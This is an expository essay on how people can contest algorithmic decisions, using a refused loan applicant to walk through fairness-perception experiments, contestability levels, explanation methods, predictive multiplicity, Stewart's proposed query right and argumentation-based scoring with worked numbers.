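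Tom Tyler, also a psychologist, extended the idea to obedience to the law. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) reports his finding that people comply because they regard authorities and their procedures as proper, and not only because the results suit them. They accept even adverse decisions more willingly when the authority gives reasons they can follow and shows that it is neutral, will hear them and respects them. Abiri argues that an AI system can likewise be accurate and safe and still provoke resistance if the people under it do not recognise its authority, and so wants the law to guarantee them a credible review of its decisions.

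The premises are these:

1. Organisations need people to go along with decisions they dislike.
2. People go along more readily when they think the procedure was fair.
3. Having a say makes people think a procedure fair, even if someone else decides.
4. The same holds when an AI system produces the output behind the decision.

Researchers established the middle two mainly in studies of judges, police officers and managers. The last is an empirical claim about AI systems, and for a long time it had little direct evidence. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) found 39 studies of how people perceive the fairness of algorithmic decisions, with more than 25,000 observations in total. At least 23 took place in the United States, and most of the 39 focused on whether results were fairly distributed. Fewer looked at procedural fairness or *informational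 fairness* (whether people get an adequate explanation).

### Kim's loan

Yurrita Semperena and colleagues measured both in an experiment that they published in 2023. They recruited 279 adults from an online panel and kept 267 after attention checks. Everyone read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had just rejected an online request for a loan. The researchers varied the rest of the story at random:

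- Kim either received no explanation or learned how much each factor had counted and what changes would have led to approval.
- The system either decided alone or passed cases to a bank employee when its confidence was low.
- Kim either had no appeal, could object and send new information for the same system to reconsider, or could ask a different human for a completely new decision on the information already supplied. In versions where an employee had overseen the first decision, the same employee also oversaw the reconsideration.
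- The loan was for a house or for a holiday.

This made 24 versions, and each participant saw one. Participants then rated the fairness of the process on a scale from −3 to 3.

Explanations improved ratings of informational fairness (partial eta squared of 0.22), and appeals improved ratings of procedural fairness (0.14). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for, after setting aside the variation due to the others, and researchers conventionally call 0.14 or more a large effect. The version without an appeal included the usual excuse that time constraints ruled one out, but participants still rated it clearly lower. Procedural fairness also predicted participants' overall verdict much more strongly than informational fairness did (regression coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27).

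Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Yet 75 of the 267 participants, including some who had read that an employee was involved, asked in their comments for more human involvement. The employee in the story handled only the cases where the system was unsure, which may have been less involvement than these participants wanted. In a later experiment on who decides, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that human intervention improved perceptions of fairness (*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*).

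So far the results favour the argument from acceptance. The ratings of two particular items, Kim's voice in the process and Kim's influence over the result, are less encouraging:

| Kim's options | Voice | Influence over the result |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information; the same system reconsiders | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| A different human decides afresh on the same information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

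The option to appeal raised the rating for voice by at least a full point, but every figure in the table is negative, meaning that participants on average disagreed that Kim had a say even when Kim could appeal. The largest effect by far, a partial eta squared of 0.46, was on an item about whether the process allowed correction. That is close to asking whether Kim could appeal, and participants had just read the answer.

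### Voice that changes nothing

Appeals did less well in a large online experiment on social media content moderation, which Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios reported in 2020 in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*. They compared several forms of appeal with having none. None improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy people found the algorithmic decision, or how much control they felt. In their written appeals, people objected to the particular decision, but also to moderation as a goal, the use of automation, and the inconsistency of the whole system.

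Those written appeals may explain why the two experiments had different results. Kim's story concerned a single loan, and both appeals offered another review of it. Someone who thinks a platform has no right to remove such posts gains little from another review of one post. The results may also differ because a bank's right to refuse a loan is familiar and fairly uncontroversial. Abiri makes a related point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that hears appeals about content on the company's platforms. Its procedures can make moderation less arbitrary, but they cannot justify the company having so much power over public speech.

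People can also care more about the result than about the procedure. In a study of US Facebook users, researchers randomly attributed moderation decisions to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Whether users agreed with a decision affected how legitimate they found it more than the process did. This is consistent with Tyler, since process can still matter when the outcome matters more, but it limits how much goodwill an organisation can expect from an appeals form.

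People who have used appeals give a bleaker account. In *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, Are (2025) studied people who had tried to recover posts or accounts through the platforms' automated appeals. They worked in fields such as activism, sex work and sex education, and Are found that loopholes in the appeals left room for discrimination. These users had all had posts or accounts removed, so they don't represent everyone who appeals. But they had been through the process themselves, whereas the panel members had only read about Kim.

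An appeal that never changes anything is thus a poor way to win acceptance, at least from people who find out. It would be worse if it worked. Suppose a bank invites every refused applicant to write in, thanks each of them warmly, and never reopens a file. If the applicants go away satisfied, the bank has all the acceptance it wanted, but the woman with the namesake still has another person's debt on her record. The wish for acceptance can give an organisation a motive to hear people, but it doesn't settle what the organisation should do with what it hears. That has to come from accuracy, which requires the bank to act on a sound correction, or from agency, which requires it to give a real answer.

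### Fair in whose eyes

For the same reason, ratings of fairness cannot show whether an appeal corrects errors. Participants in the loan experiment judged only a description of a procedure. No appeal took place, and they did not learn whether the bank had been right to reject Kim.

Participants judged the two appeals to be about equally fair overall. The ratings differed on only one item, whether the process was ethical, where participants favoured a fresh decision by a different human. That appeal would probably not help the woman with the namesake, because the new person would decide on the information already in the file, which includes the default. If she could object and send new information, she could prove that the default is not hers, and the system would score a corrected file.

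People may also have something other than accuracy in mind when they call a review fair. In a 2022 study, Lyons and other colleagues asked people to choose between reviews that differed in who conducted them, how they were conducted and how long they took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, and they thought human review with participation was the fairest. They hoped the reviewer would understand their situation fully and accurately, which is directly relevant to correcting mistakes, but their reasons also included a better chance of a favourable outcome. An applicant whom a bank had rightly refused might think a review very fair if it reversed the decision, even though the reversal would be a mistake.

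The bank could also correct an error without changing the applicant's opinion of its fairness. If it compared names and dates of birth before scoring anyone, it could remove the false default without her ever knowing it had been there.

To find out whether its appeals correct mistakes, the bank would need to estimate *s*, the share of wrong decisions that its reviewers reverse, and *f*, the share of right decisions that they reverse. It could take test files whose correct result it knows, put mistakes into some of them, and send them all through review with realistic appeal letters. It could then count how many of the mistakes the reviewers found and how many right decisions they reversed. A survey of applicants would not provide these estimates, because most applicants do not know whether the decision about them was right.

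## What evidence can overturn a decision

When a bank tests its reviewers by planting mistakes in files, it knows which decisions they should reverse. In a real appeal nobody knows this beforehand, so the reviewer has to judge whether the evidence shows that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues try to work out which kinds of evidence can show this. They hold the decision-maker to its own aims and tolerance for risk, partly because most disputes are negotiated and never reach a court. If a bank is sincere about its lending criteria, proof that it misapplied them should be enough to change its decision.

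### Three versions of one decision

Write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The *normatively correct* decision matches that fact:

normatively correct decision = *y*.

Nobody can observe *y* when the application comes in. The bank can only collect facts that tend to go with repayment, such as income and past debts, and lend when repayment is likely enough. Let *x* stand for the true facts about the applicant, and *p*(*x*) for the true probability that someone with those facts repays. (Earlier, *p* was the bank's estimate. From here on the estimate is *p̂*.) The *epistemically correct* decision is the one that the true facts warrant at the bank's threshold *t*:

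epistemically correct decision = 1 if *p*(*x*) ≥ *t*, otherwise 0.

The bank has neither *p* nor, for certain, *x*. It has a model's estimate *p̂* and the facts in its records, *x̃*, which may be wrong. So what it does is this:

actual decision = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) ≥ *t*, otherwise 0.

For the woman with the namesake, *x̃* contains a default that *x* does not, *p̂*(*x̃*) is 0.56 and *t* is 0.60.

A refusal can be justified by the evidence and still misjudge the person. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant whose whole record suggests she would default, but who would later have won the lottery and repaid the loan. No evidence available at the time could have shown that the bank was wrong about her.

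These definitions give four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds at the top:

| Level | What the decision subject can show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged her: she would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true facts warranted approval at the bank's own threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | The model leads to a wrong decision on some file close to hers |
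| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some file close to hers |

If an applicant's file is accurate, a wrong decision about her means that the model decides wrongly somewhere among cases like hers, including her own, and a wrong decision requires a wrong estimate. But a wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, and an error in a similar case doesn't prove that the decision about her was wrong. Most models are wrong about somebody, so an applicant who proves only that there is an error among cases like hers has proved something that was probably true of every applicant.

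### Errors in the neighbourhood

Researchers in explainable AI often say their methods help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues trace the idea to Selbst and Barocas, who argued in 2018 that an explanation of a model's behaviour can expose a mistake by clashing with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three popular methods and pair each with a rule of thumb that its explanations might contradict.

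To produce a *counterfactual explanation*, a program searches for the smallest change to a loan applicant's file that would have reversed the model-based decision. The bank can then tell her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. A related rule of thumb, called continuity, is that people with nearly identical files should get the same decision.

*LIME*, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of the file, records the model's estimate for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. A positive weight on income means that, near this applicant, more income raises the estimate. People usually expect that effect, so a negative weight on income would look suspicious.

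*Anchors* searches for a short rule that, when it applies, almost always gives the same decision on files like the applicant's. For example, the rule might be that a recent default combined with a long repayment period leads to refusal. Such a rule can conflict with a belief that certain other facts are enough to justify approval.

Freiesleben and colleagues tried the methods on 1,000 German credit records. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should hardly matter and, if it does, should count against the applicant. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight. The tree was deliberately overfitted and classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been right about 70% of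 the time.

If the two files deserve the same decision, the mistake could be the approval. In an artificial example from the paper, each applicant has a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repayment. The model estimates this probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* when it is above, and the bank approves applicants whose estimate is above 0.5. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while her near neighbour at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. (The paper puts the neighbour at 0.25, but the estimate there is exactly 0.5, which its own rule would refuse.) Both true probabilities are below 0.5, so the bank should refuse both applicants, and the mistake the first applicant has found is her neighbour's approval.

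LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Around *x* = 0.6 in the same example, the model's estimate falls as the true probability rises, so LIME's weight has the wrong sign. The estimate for a person at 0.55 is 0.90. Yet the model correctly approves everyone in that area. We can infer even a wrong estimate from the weight only if the weighted sum fits the model closely, with a mean squared error smaller than the variance that the suspicious feature contributes to the sum. Otherwise the odd weight may come from LIME's approximation.

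The paper is less convincing on Anchors. In the German records, a simpler tree refused all 83 training applicants who had certain types of current account and wanted more than 31 months to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this with a rule that people with certain savings should get long loans. Ten applicants satisfied both rules. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such an overlap guarantees a wrong decision somewhere nearby if it is larger than the anchor's rate of exceptions. But if the savings rule is correct, it already shows that all ten refusals are wrong, without the anchor. The paper's counterexample avoids this result because the person in it falls outside the rule. The difficulty for a real applicant is establishing a rule with no exceptions.

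Rules of thumb have exceptions, and a conflict with a rule is not evidence against a decision if the rule does not apply to the case. A lender may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently even if they are otherwise similar, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the loan agreement. A higher income does not always make an applicant a safer borrower, because very high incomes sometimes come with irregular self-employment and a large debt can outweigh a good salary.

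These explanations still have a use. Huang and Grote adopt a lower standard, under which evidence only has to show a possibility of error serious enough to start a review. The German applicant's 38 seems to meet that standard. An officer who saw that result should review the file, though she might refuse again.

### The explanation a person happens to get

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactual explanations, mainly because so many are true of the same decision. Kenji, a job applicant in one of their examples, would have got the job with another year of experience, and also if he had been white. The usual methods look for the smallest change, so they might report only the year of experience. An employer who can choose among true explanations also has a reason to avoid the damaging ones.

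Checking for discrimination one counterfactual at a time is laborious because combinations of characteristics must be tested too. An employer may refuse to interview a woman who is not white, and would also have refused a white woman or a non-white man with the same file, but would have interviewed a white man with that file. Two characteristics that each take two values require three tests, and ten require 1,023.

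A second kind of error occurs when a pattern that is sound in general does not fit the person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The explanation shows the pattern behind his result, but it is useful to him only if he, or someone helping him, knows enough about diet and blood disorders to see why the pattern fails in his case.

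Counterfactuals reveal errors in the data less reliably than other errors. The woman with the namesake might read, correctly, that she would have got the loan with a higher income, which gives her no reason to suspect an error. Only a counterfactual that mentions the default would alert her, and a search for the smallest change is not especially likely to find it. Showing her the file is easier and always works, provided that she reads it.

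### A false entry

Once she has seen the file, her argument is short. She proves that the default belongs to another woman, the bank removes it, and the model runs again on the corrected facts. The estimate rises from 0.56 to 0.64:

*p̂*(*x̃*) = 0.56 < 0.60 ≤ 0.64 = *p̂*(*x*).

By its own rule, the bank should now lend. This conclusion only requires the model to give the right decision on her corrected file, and the bank can hardly dispute that, since it relied on the same model to refuse her. The paper's theorem for cases like this makes a stronger assumption, that the model's decisions are epistemically correct, which is not true of any real lender's model on every file.

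The model may still be overestimating a true probability of 0.58. In that case the original refusal was correct by accident. The bank would need other evidence to justify refusing, because neither the false default nor the corrected estimate supports a refusal.

A credit file combines information from the applicant, the bank's own databases, and sometimes public records and court judgments. Freiesleben and colleagues mention errors such as out-of-date employment details, duplicate entries in a credit history, and records of a different person with the same name. Some facts are uncertain rather than false. A self-employed applicant's monthly income may vary so much that no single figure is right, so it makes sense to run the model at both ends of the range. If the estimate is above the threshold at one end and below it at the other, correcting the file won't settle the decision.

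The applicant needs the second run as well as the correction, because the false entry may not have affected the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people try a limited number of alternative inputs themselves. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) supports a similar right, arguing that people cannot verify an explanation without evidence they can test. Freiesleben and colleagues also think European data protection law arguably already entitles people to much of this evidence.

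### A hundred equally good models

The other applicant also scored 0.56, but her file is accurate, so she has nothing to correct. She could still ask whether a different model would have approved her. Some of the many choices developers make when they build a model reflect knowledge of lending, some are conventions, and some are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but give different results for particular people.

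*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defined this situation as *predictive multiplicity* and recommended that developers report it, partly so that people could challenge decisions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the idea from yes-or-no predictions to risk estimates. Researchers call a collection of equally good models a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the models should come from the same selection process, so that they fit both the data and the developers' knowledge of lending equally well.

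Suppose the bank draws 100 such models at random, and 38 of them would approve the applicant. Her true facts warrant either approval or refusal. If they warrant approval, the 62 models that refuse her are wrong. If they warrant refusal, the 38 that approve her are wrong. At least 38 of the 100 are wrong about her either way, so the estimated lower bound on the probability of error is

min(0.38, 0.62) = 0.38.

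With a sample of only 100, the true bound could easily be five points higher or lower. The estimate is also slightly low on average because it always takes the smaller of the two shares.

The 0.38 is the minimum chance that a model drawn at random, before anyone knows its decision, gets her case wrong. It is not the minimum chance that the bank was wrong to refuse her, because the bank has already drawn its model and that model led to a refusal. If her facts warrant refusal, the bank's decision was correct and the 38 models that would have approved her are the ones in error. The bound would also be 0.38 if 62 models approved her and 38 refused, although her case would then look much stronger.

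Agreement among the models also does not prove that they are right. If the bank ran the uncorrected file of the woman with the namesake through all 100 models, every one might reject her because of the same false default, and the estimated bound would be zero. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming correct data. It would be more useful for her to ask the bank to run her corrected file through the 100 models. If 90 of them approved it, the bank could not easily dismiss her 0.64 as a quirk of one model.

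Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the same quantity the *conflict ratio* and measured how often it was above zero in records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For 48% of the people, at least one of 500 decision trees of similar quality disagreed with the rest. In a complete set of more than two million trees, the figure was 52%. Because a single dissenting tree is enough to count, the results do not mean that half of the predictions were close to coin tosses.

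The bank can also influence the figure by how it chooses the set of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half of the cases were coin tosses. When they trained 10,000 models on the same sample and varied only the settings, they found far too little disagreement. When they instead trained each model on a different random selection from that sample, 200 models were enough to come close to the true figure. A bank that varies only the settings could therefore report near-unanimity in good faith. The researchers warn that a ratio of zero is inconclusive.

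A loose definition of "equally good" models can weaken the case for overturning a decision. In a test on employment records, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted every model whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's, which was about 78%. A lender could reasonably object if its decision were challenged using a model that is right 68% of the time.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. They prove that if two models disagree substantially about many people, at least one of the models can be improved. Suppose that for a large group of past borrowers, model A's estimates of the probability of repayment average 0.70 and model B's average 0.50, and that 52% of the group repaid. Model A's estimates are too high for this group, and lowering them by 0.18 makes the model more accurate. After a limited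 number of such corrections, the two models agree about almost everyone. On this view, multiplicity persists because developers restrict themselves to one type of model, such as decision trees of a certain depth, while the corrected model may not belong to any standard type.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, tried a version of this procedure with 25 models on each of four datasets. Pairs of models disagreed 91% to 99.8% less often, and accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6%. They note that the resulting consensus is harder to challenge than any single model, which helps an applicant only if the consensus is right about her. Because the procedure works on disagreements, it does not correct errors that all 25 models share. Each correction also moves a model partly towards the real results and partly towards the average of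 the models, although the researchers kept only corrections that reduced the error.

Another of their methods should worry anyone who hopes to be treated as an exception. If a borrower repaid a loan when the models on average rated repayment very unlikely, the method can classify her record as an outlier and change it to a default in the data used to train later models.

Reconciliation poses a further problem for lenders because it requires outcomes for the people about whom the models disagree. A bank cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has the least data on applicants like this one.

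Predictions about some people remain in dispute however much data there is. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two models still disagree after being reconciled. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts, or giving Kasey the benefit of the doubt by using the more favourable prediction. The second option is feasible for an organisation when there are few people like him.

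The applicant can claim little more than that from 38 models out of 100. Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the evidence that can justify a reversal, but their theorem does not show that the bank was wrong to refuse her. If the bank reversed every refusal on which the models disagreed this much, it would in effect lower its threshold for approval, and it would have to explain why it let equally doubtful approvals stand. Human oversight, which Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend for such cases, is more defensible. It could matter most to people who already have reason to distrust lenders. Haghighat and colleagues report earlier findings that predictions vary most near the threshold and that this variation disproportionately affects minority groups.

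### Facts with no field in the file

The applicant may also know something relevant that the bank never asked about. Say she has paid her rent on time for ten years, and the bank's form has no place for rent. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact *e* *overruling evidence* if adding it changes the decision that the facts warrant. For a refused applicant, this means

*p*(*x*) < *t* ≤ *p*(*x*, *e*).

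One paper gives the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts, handwritten notes and a version history of the essay. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the school knew, but it is no longer reasonable once the school has seen the drafts. The paper appeals here to the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947. Under this principle, people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

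An applicant just below the threshold can overturn a refusal with quite ordinary facts, because the strength of the evidence needed depends on how far below it she was. At a repayment probability of 0.56, the odds of repayment are 56 to 44, and the bank wants at least 60 to 40. By Bayes' rule, the rent record is enough if, among people with files like hers, it is about 1.18 times as common among those who repay as among those who do not. This would be true if, for example, 59% of those who repay and 50% of those who do not could produce one. An applicant at 0.30 would need evidence 3.5 times as common among those who repay.

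Freiesleben and colleagues offer a supporting theorem that, with ideal models, decisions using more facts produce no more normatively incorrect results than decisions using fewer. As a claim about the number of errors, this is true at a threshold of 0.50 but can fail at others. Suppose each applicant in a group has a 65% chance of repaying. A bank with a threshold of 0.60 lends to all of them and is wrong in 35% of cases. A new fact then splits the group into two halves, one with a 75% chance of repaying and the other with a 55% chance. The bank lends to the first half and is wrong in 25% of cases. It refuses the second half and is wrong in 55% of cases, because those applicants would have repaid. Its overall error rate rises from 35% to 40%.

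The bank is still better off. If it earns 1 on a good loan and loses 1.5 on a bad one, its average profit per applicant rises from 0.125 to about 0.19. More evidence lets it make less costly mistakes, and here the additional mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid. The theorem therefore needs to be restated in terms of the decision-maker's losses, which gives decision subjects a weaker guarantee than it first appears to.

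The theorem also assumes that the bank knows the new fact about everyone, but in an appeal, people choose what to send. The applicant will send her rent receipts and may leave out a debt she took on last month, so a reviewer has good reason to ask for related records before relying on the receipts.

In practice, the bank seldom has a model that includes the new fact, so it usually cannot calculate *p*(*x*, *e*). The applicant has to explain why ten years of rent payments should count and by how much, and the two sides negotiate. Freiesleben and colleagues think the bank should be most willing to listen when its model performs poorly or is very uncertain about the person. Poor performance may be a sign that the file is missing important information.

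### The bank's own standards

An applicant can use any of this evidence without questioning the bank's goals, which makes it persuasive to the bank. But Freiesleben and colleagues also take as given the threshold of 0.60 and the decision to judge people by their probability of repayment. They leave ethical objections to research on fairness. If past discrimination has left one group poorer and less able to repay, *p*(*x*) will reflect it, and a refusal based on a perfectly accurate probability will still count as "epistemically correct".

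The 100 models also might not reveal that a decision had an improper basis. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data. Gender influenced one model's predictions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A woman refused by the model that used gender would find no disagreement between the two, no false entry in her file, and perhaps no missing fact. But a counterfactual explanation might show her that a man with the same file would have got the loan. Counterfactuals can therefore be very good evidence that the reason for a decision was not allowed, even though they are poor evidence that an estimate is wrong.

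The framework also works best when the bank wants to find its own mistakes, because it holds the file, runs the model and would have to train the other 99 models. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence, and who should mediate, when the bank does not want to look for mistakes.

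## Questioning the system and exchanging arguments

An applicant who could run the bank's model herself would depend less on the bank's willingness to look for its own mistakes. Huang and Grote propose letting people affected by a decision do this a limited number of times. The applicant chooses which details of her file to change, and the bank tells her what the model would have decided with those changes. Stewart develops a similar idea into a legal right called *counterfactual interrogation*, with deadlines, limits and penalties.

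In an ordinary counterfactual explanation, the bank picks which detail of the application to change. If the applicant picks it instead, she can test her own suspicions. Kyle Behm, whose personality test counted against him, could ask what would have happened with a better test result, and then with a different race. The woman with the namesake could delete the default and see her score rise from 0.56 to 0.64.

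### Fifty queries

Under Stewart's proposal, a person has 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to a test version of the system. She can then submit up to 50 altered copies of her file. For each copy she gets a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but no information about the model's internals. The organisation must run the tests on the model it used for the decision. If it has not kept that model, she gets a legal presumption in her favour.

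Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer. An employer rejected her because its system gave her 0.42 and the threshold was 0.60. She tries four changes, one at a time:

| Change to Maria's application | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year 2011 instead of 1991 | 0.71 |
| "Spring Boot, REST" instead of "J2EE, SOAP" | 0.69 |
| "Extensive full-stack" instead of "25 years enterprise" | 0.64 |
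| "Michael Gordon" instead of "Maria Gonzalez" | 0.58 |

A change is grounds for appeal if it moves a score across the threshold or shifts it by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than five for someone already near the threshold. Three or more changes that together fit a known pattern of discrimination are also grounds for appeal. The employer must then justify the difference.

Some of Maria's four results are stronger evidence than others. Stewart wants the queries to vary only details that should be irrelevant, but an employer may have good reason to want someone who knows Spring Boot and REST, which are different technologies from J2EE and SOAP. The new name changes Maria's apparent sex and ethnicity together, so she would need further queries to separate their effects. Changing the graduation year is a better test, although it also implies 20 years less experience. Stewart accepts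 that people will argue about which changes are equivalent and leaves that to an adjudicator. The five-point trigger looks too sensitive, because Stewart roughly estimates that scores vary by two to five points even when nothing relevant has changed.

Maria also had to think of these changes herself. Huang and Grote compare the decision subject to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have connected it with a personality test. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a case worker who knows the model and earlier disputes about it. Stewart proposes that the system run a standard set of 10 to 15 queries on characteristics such as race, gender, age and disability, which leaves at least 35 queries for people to test their own suspicions.

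### Gaming, privacy and copied models

An organisation has legitimate reasons to limit queries. A person who learns what leads the model to approve a loan can adjust an application without becoming a safer borrower, and Huang and Grote expect privileged people to be best at this. With enough queries, outsiders can also reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information from its outputs. The available technical protections work only if the number of queries is limited.

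Stewart argues that 50 queries are enough to detect that a model is sensitive to something but far too few to map the model. With 10 to 50 features, 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possible inputs. This argument is convincing for a complicated model but not for a simple one. If a lender's score is a weighted sum of 20 features, it has 21 unknowns (the weights and a constant), and 21 well-chosen queries with exact scores reveal the whole formula. To prevent this, the lender could round the scores or return only "approve" or "refuse", but then applicants would miss smaller effects that might have supported an appeal.

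People could also pool their queries or apply repeatedly. Stewart's answer includes a limit of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications, which fits badly with the rest of the proposal. Using the 50 queries would take five months, and the standard set alone could take more than a month. For fraud detection and national security, where people could use the answers to avoid being caught, licensed representatives would do the testing for them.

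Stewart relies on the precedent of fair housing testing in the United States. Since 1968, testers have submitted pairs of applications that differ only in a characteristic such as race, and the gaming that critics predicted never happened. But those testers see only whether a landlord accepts or rejects each application, so their experience is weak evidence about a system that returns exact scores.

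A company could also cheat by detecting the standard queries and treating them more fairly than real applications, much as carmakers have cheated in emissions tests. Stewart therefore wants regulators to run unannounced tests with unusual queries, and wants penalties for companies that process test files differently from real ones.

### What happened in court

To support the proposal, Stewart reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had some access to evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had none. Once people had access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to whether they succeeded.

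These figures do not show that access helps challengers win, and Stewart does not claim they do. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and defendants who face damaging evidence often settle. The coding makes the problem worse. One researcher coded every case, and in borderline ones recorded partial access if the challengers made specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims stayed general. Challengers who can make specific claims would probably do better regardless of access. The totals also differ slightly between the review's tables.

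Six of the cases concerned online platforms. Stewart says the challengers in all six had full access to evidence but lost because of Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Stewart concludes that evidence cannot help someone whose claim the law does not recognise. That is right, but these cases are weak support for it. In one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court relied on an anti-terrorism statute, not Section 230. It also ruled on the plaintiffs' allegations alone, before the parties had exchanged any evidence.

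### Attack and support

Queries can only vary the model's inputs. The applicant who has paid her rent on time for ten years cannot test whether this would help, because the bank's form has no place for rent. She also cannot find out by querying the model whether a threshold of 0.60 is too cautious, so she has to argue both points.

*Computational argumentation* is a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a graph, with arguments as points and arrows showing which arguments attack or support others. A program recalculates the conclusion when someone adds an argument. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* gives the example of a lender that requires continuous employment, defined as having a job and no career breaks. One refused applicant objects to the result, with evidence that her employer encouraged her to take a break for training. Another objects to the reasoning because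 it penalises parental leave. A regulator might object to the definition itself. The lender then needs a way to revise the rule, such as adding an exception for parental leave. The paper sets aside disputes about input data as trivial because the model need not change, but a false input is the whole problem for the woman with the namesake. It also acknowledges that no one has yet built a complete system of this kind.

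Henin, who also studied the algorithm that allocates donor hearts in France, and his supervisor, Daniel Le Métayer, built an early prototype called Algocate and applied it to credit decisions. In their framework, the justification for a decision has to cite a norm independent of the model, such as a lending rule, and give evidence that the norm applies to the case. Describing how the model reached the decision is not enough.

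The simplest argument graphs have no numbers. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that already stand attack all of its attackers. Suppose the claim is that a bank should lend to an applicant. A default in her file attacks the claim, and her reply that the default belongs to another woman attacks the default. Nothing attacks her reply, so both her reply and the claim stand. If the bank answers that the letter supporting her reply is a forgery, and she has no response, the claim falls.

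### One graph in numbers

Real arguments differ in strength, so many systems give each one a *base score* between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is on its own. A common rule for combining the scores is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, set it out as follows. If an argument has supporters with strengths *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, their combined strength is

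*S* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂) … (1 − *v*ₙ),

and the same formula gives the combined strength *A* of its attackers. An argument with base score *b* then ends with a strength of

*b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if *A* is larger than *S*, and *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) otherwise.

Let the claim that the bank should lend start at 0.5. The applicant's steady income supports it with strength 0.3, and the default attacks it with strength 0.8. The attack is stronger by 0.5, so the claim falls to

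0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Now the applicant adds that the default belongs to another woman and attaches the letter from the other lender. This rebuttal has strength 0.9 and attacks the default, which shrinks to

0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08.

Support now exceeds attack by 0.22, and the claim rises to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.61.

The usual cut-off for accepting a claim is 0.5, so the applicant wins with a strength of 0.61. The bank's threshold of 0.60 does not apply because it is for probabilities of repayment, which these strengths are not.

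She wins only if somebody scores her rebuttal high enough. If it scored 0.6 instead of 0.9, the default would keep a strength of 0.32, and she would lose with the claim at 0.49. The choice of rule matters just as much. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) also gives the formula for an alternative called quadratic energy. Under that rule, she loses even with the original scores, including the 0.9, because the default keeps a strength of about 0.44 and the claim ends at 0.49.

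Repeating an argument can also strengthen a claim under DF-QuAD. Without the rebuttal, five supporting arguments of strength 0.3 have a combined strength of 0.83, enough to outweigh the default and raise the claim to 0.52. An applicant could get that result by wording one weak argument in five ways, unless someone removes the duplicates.

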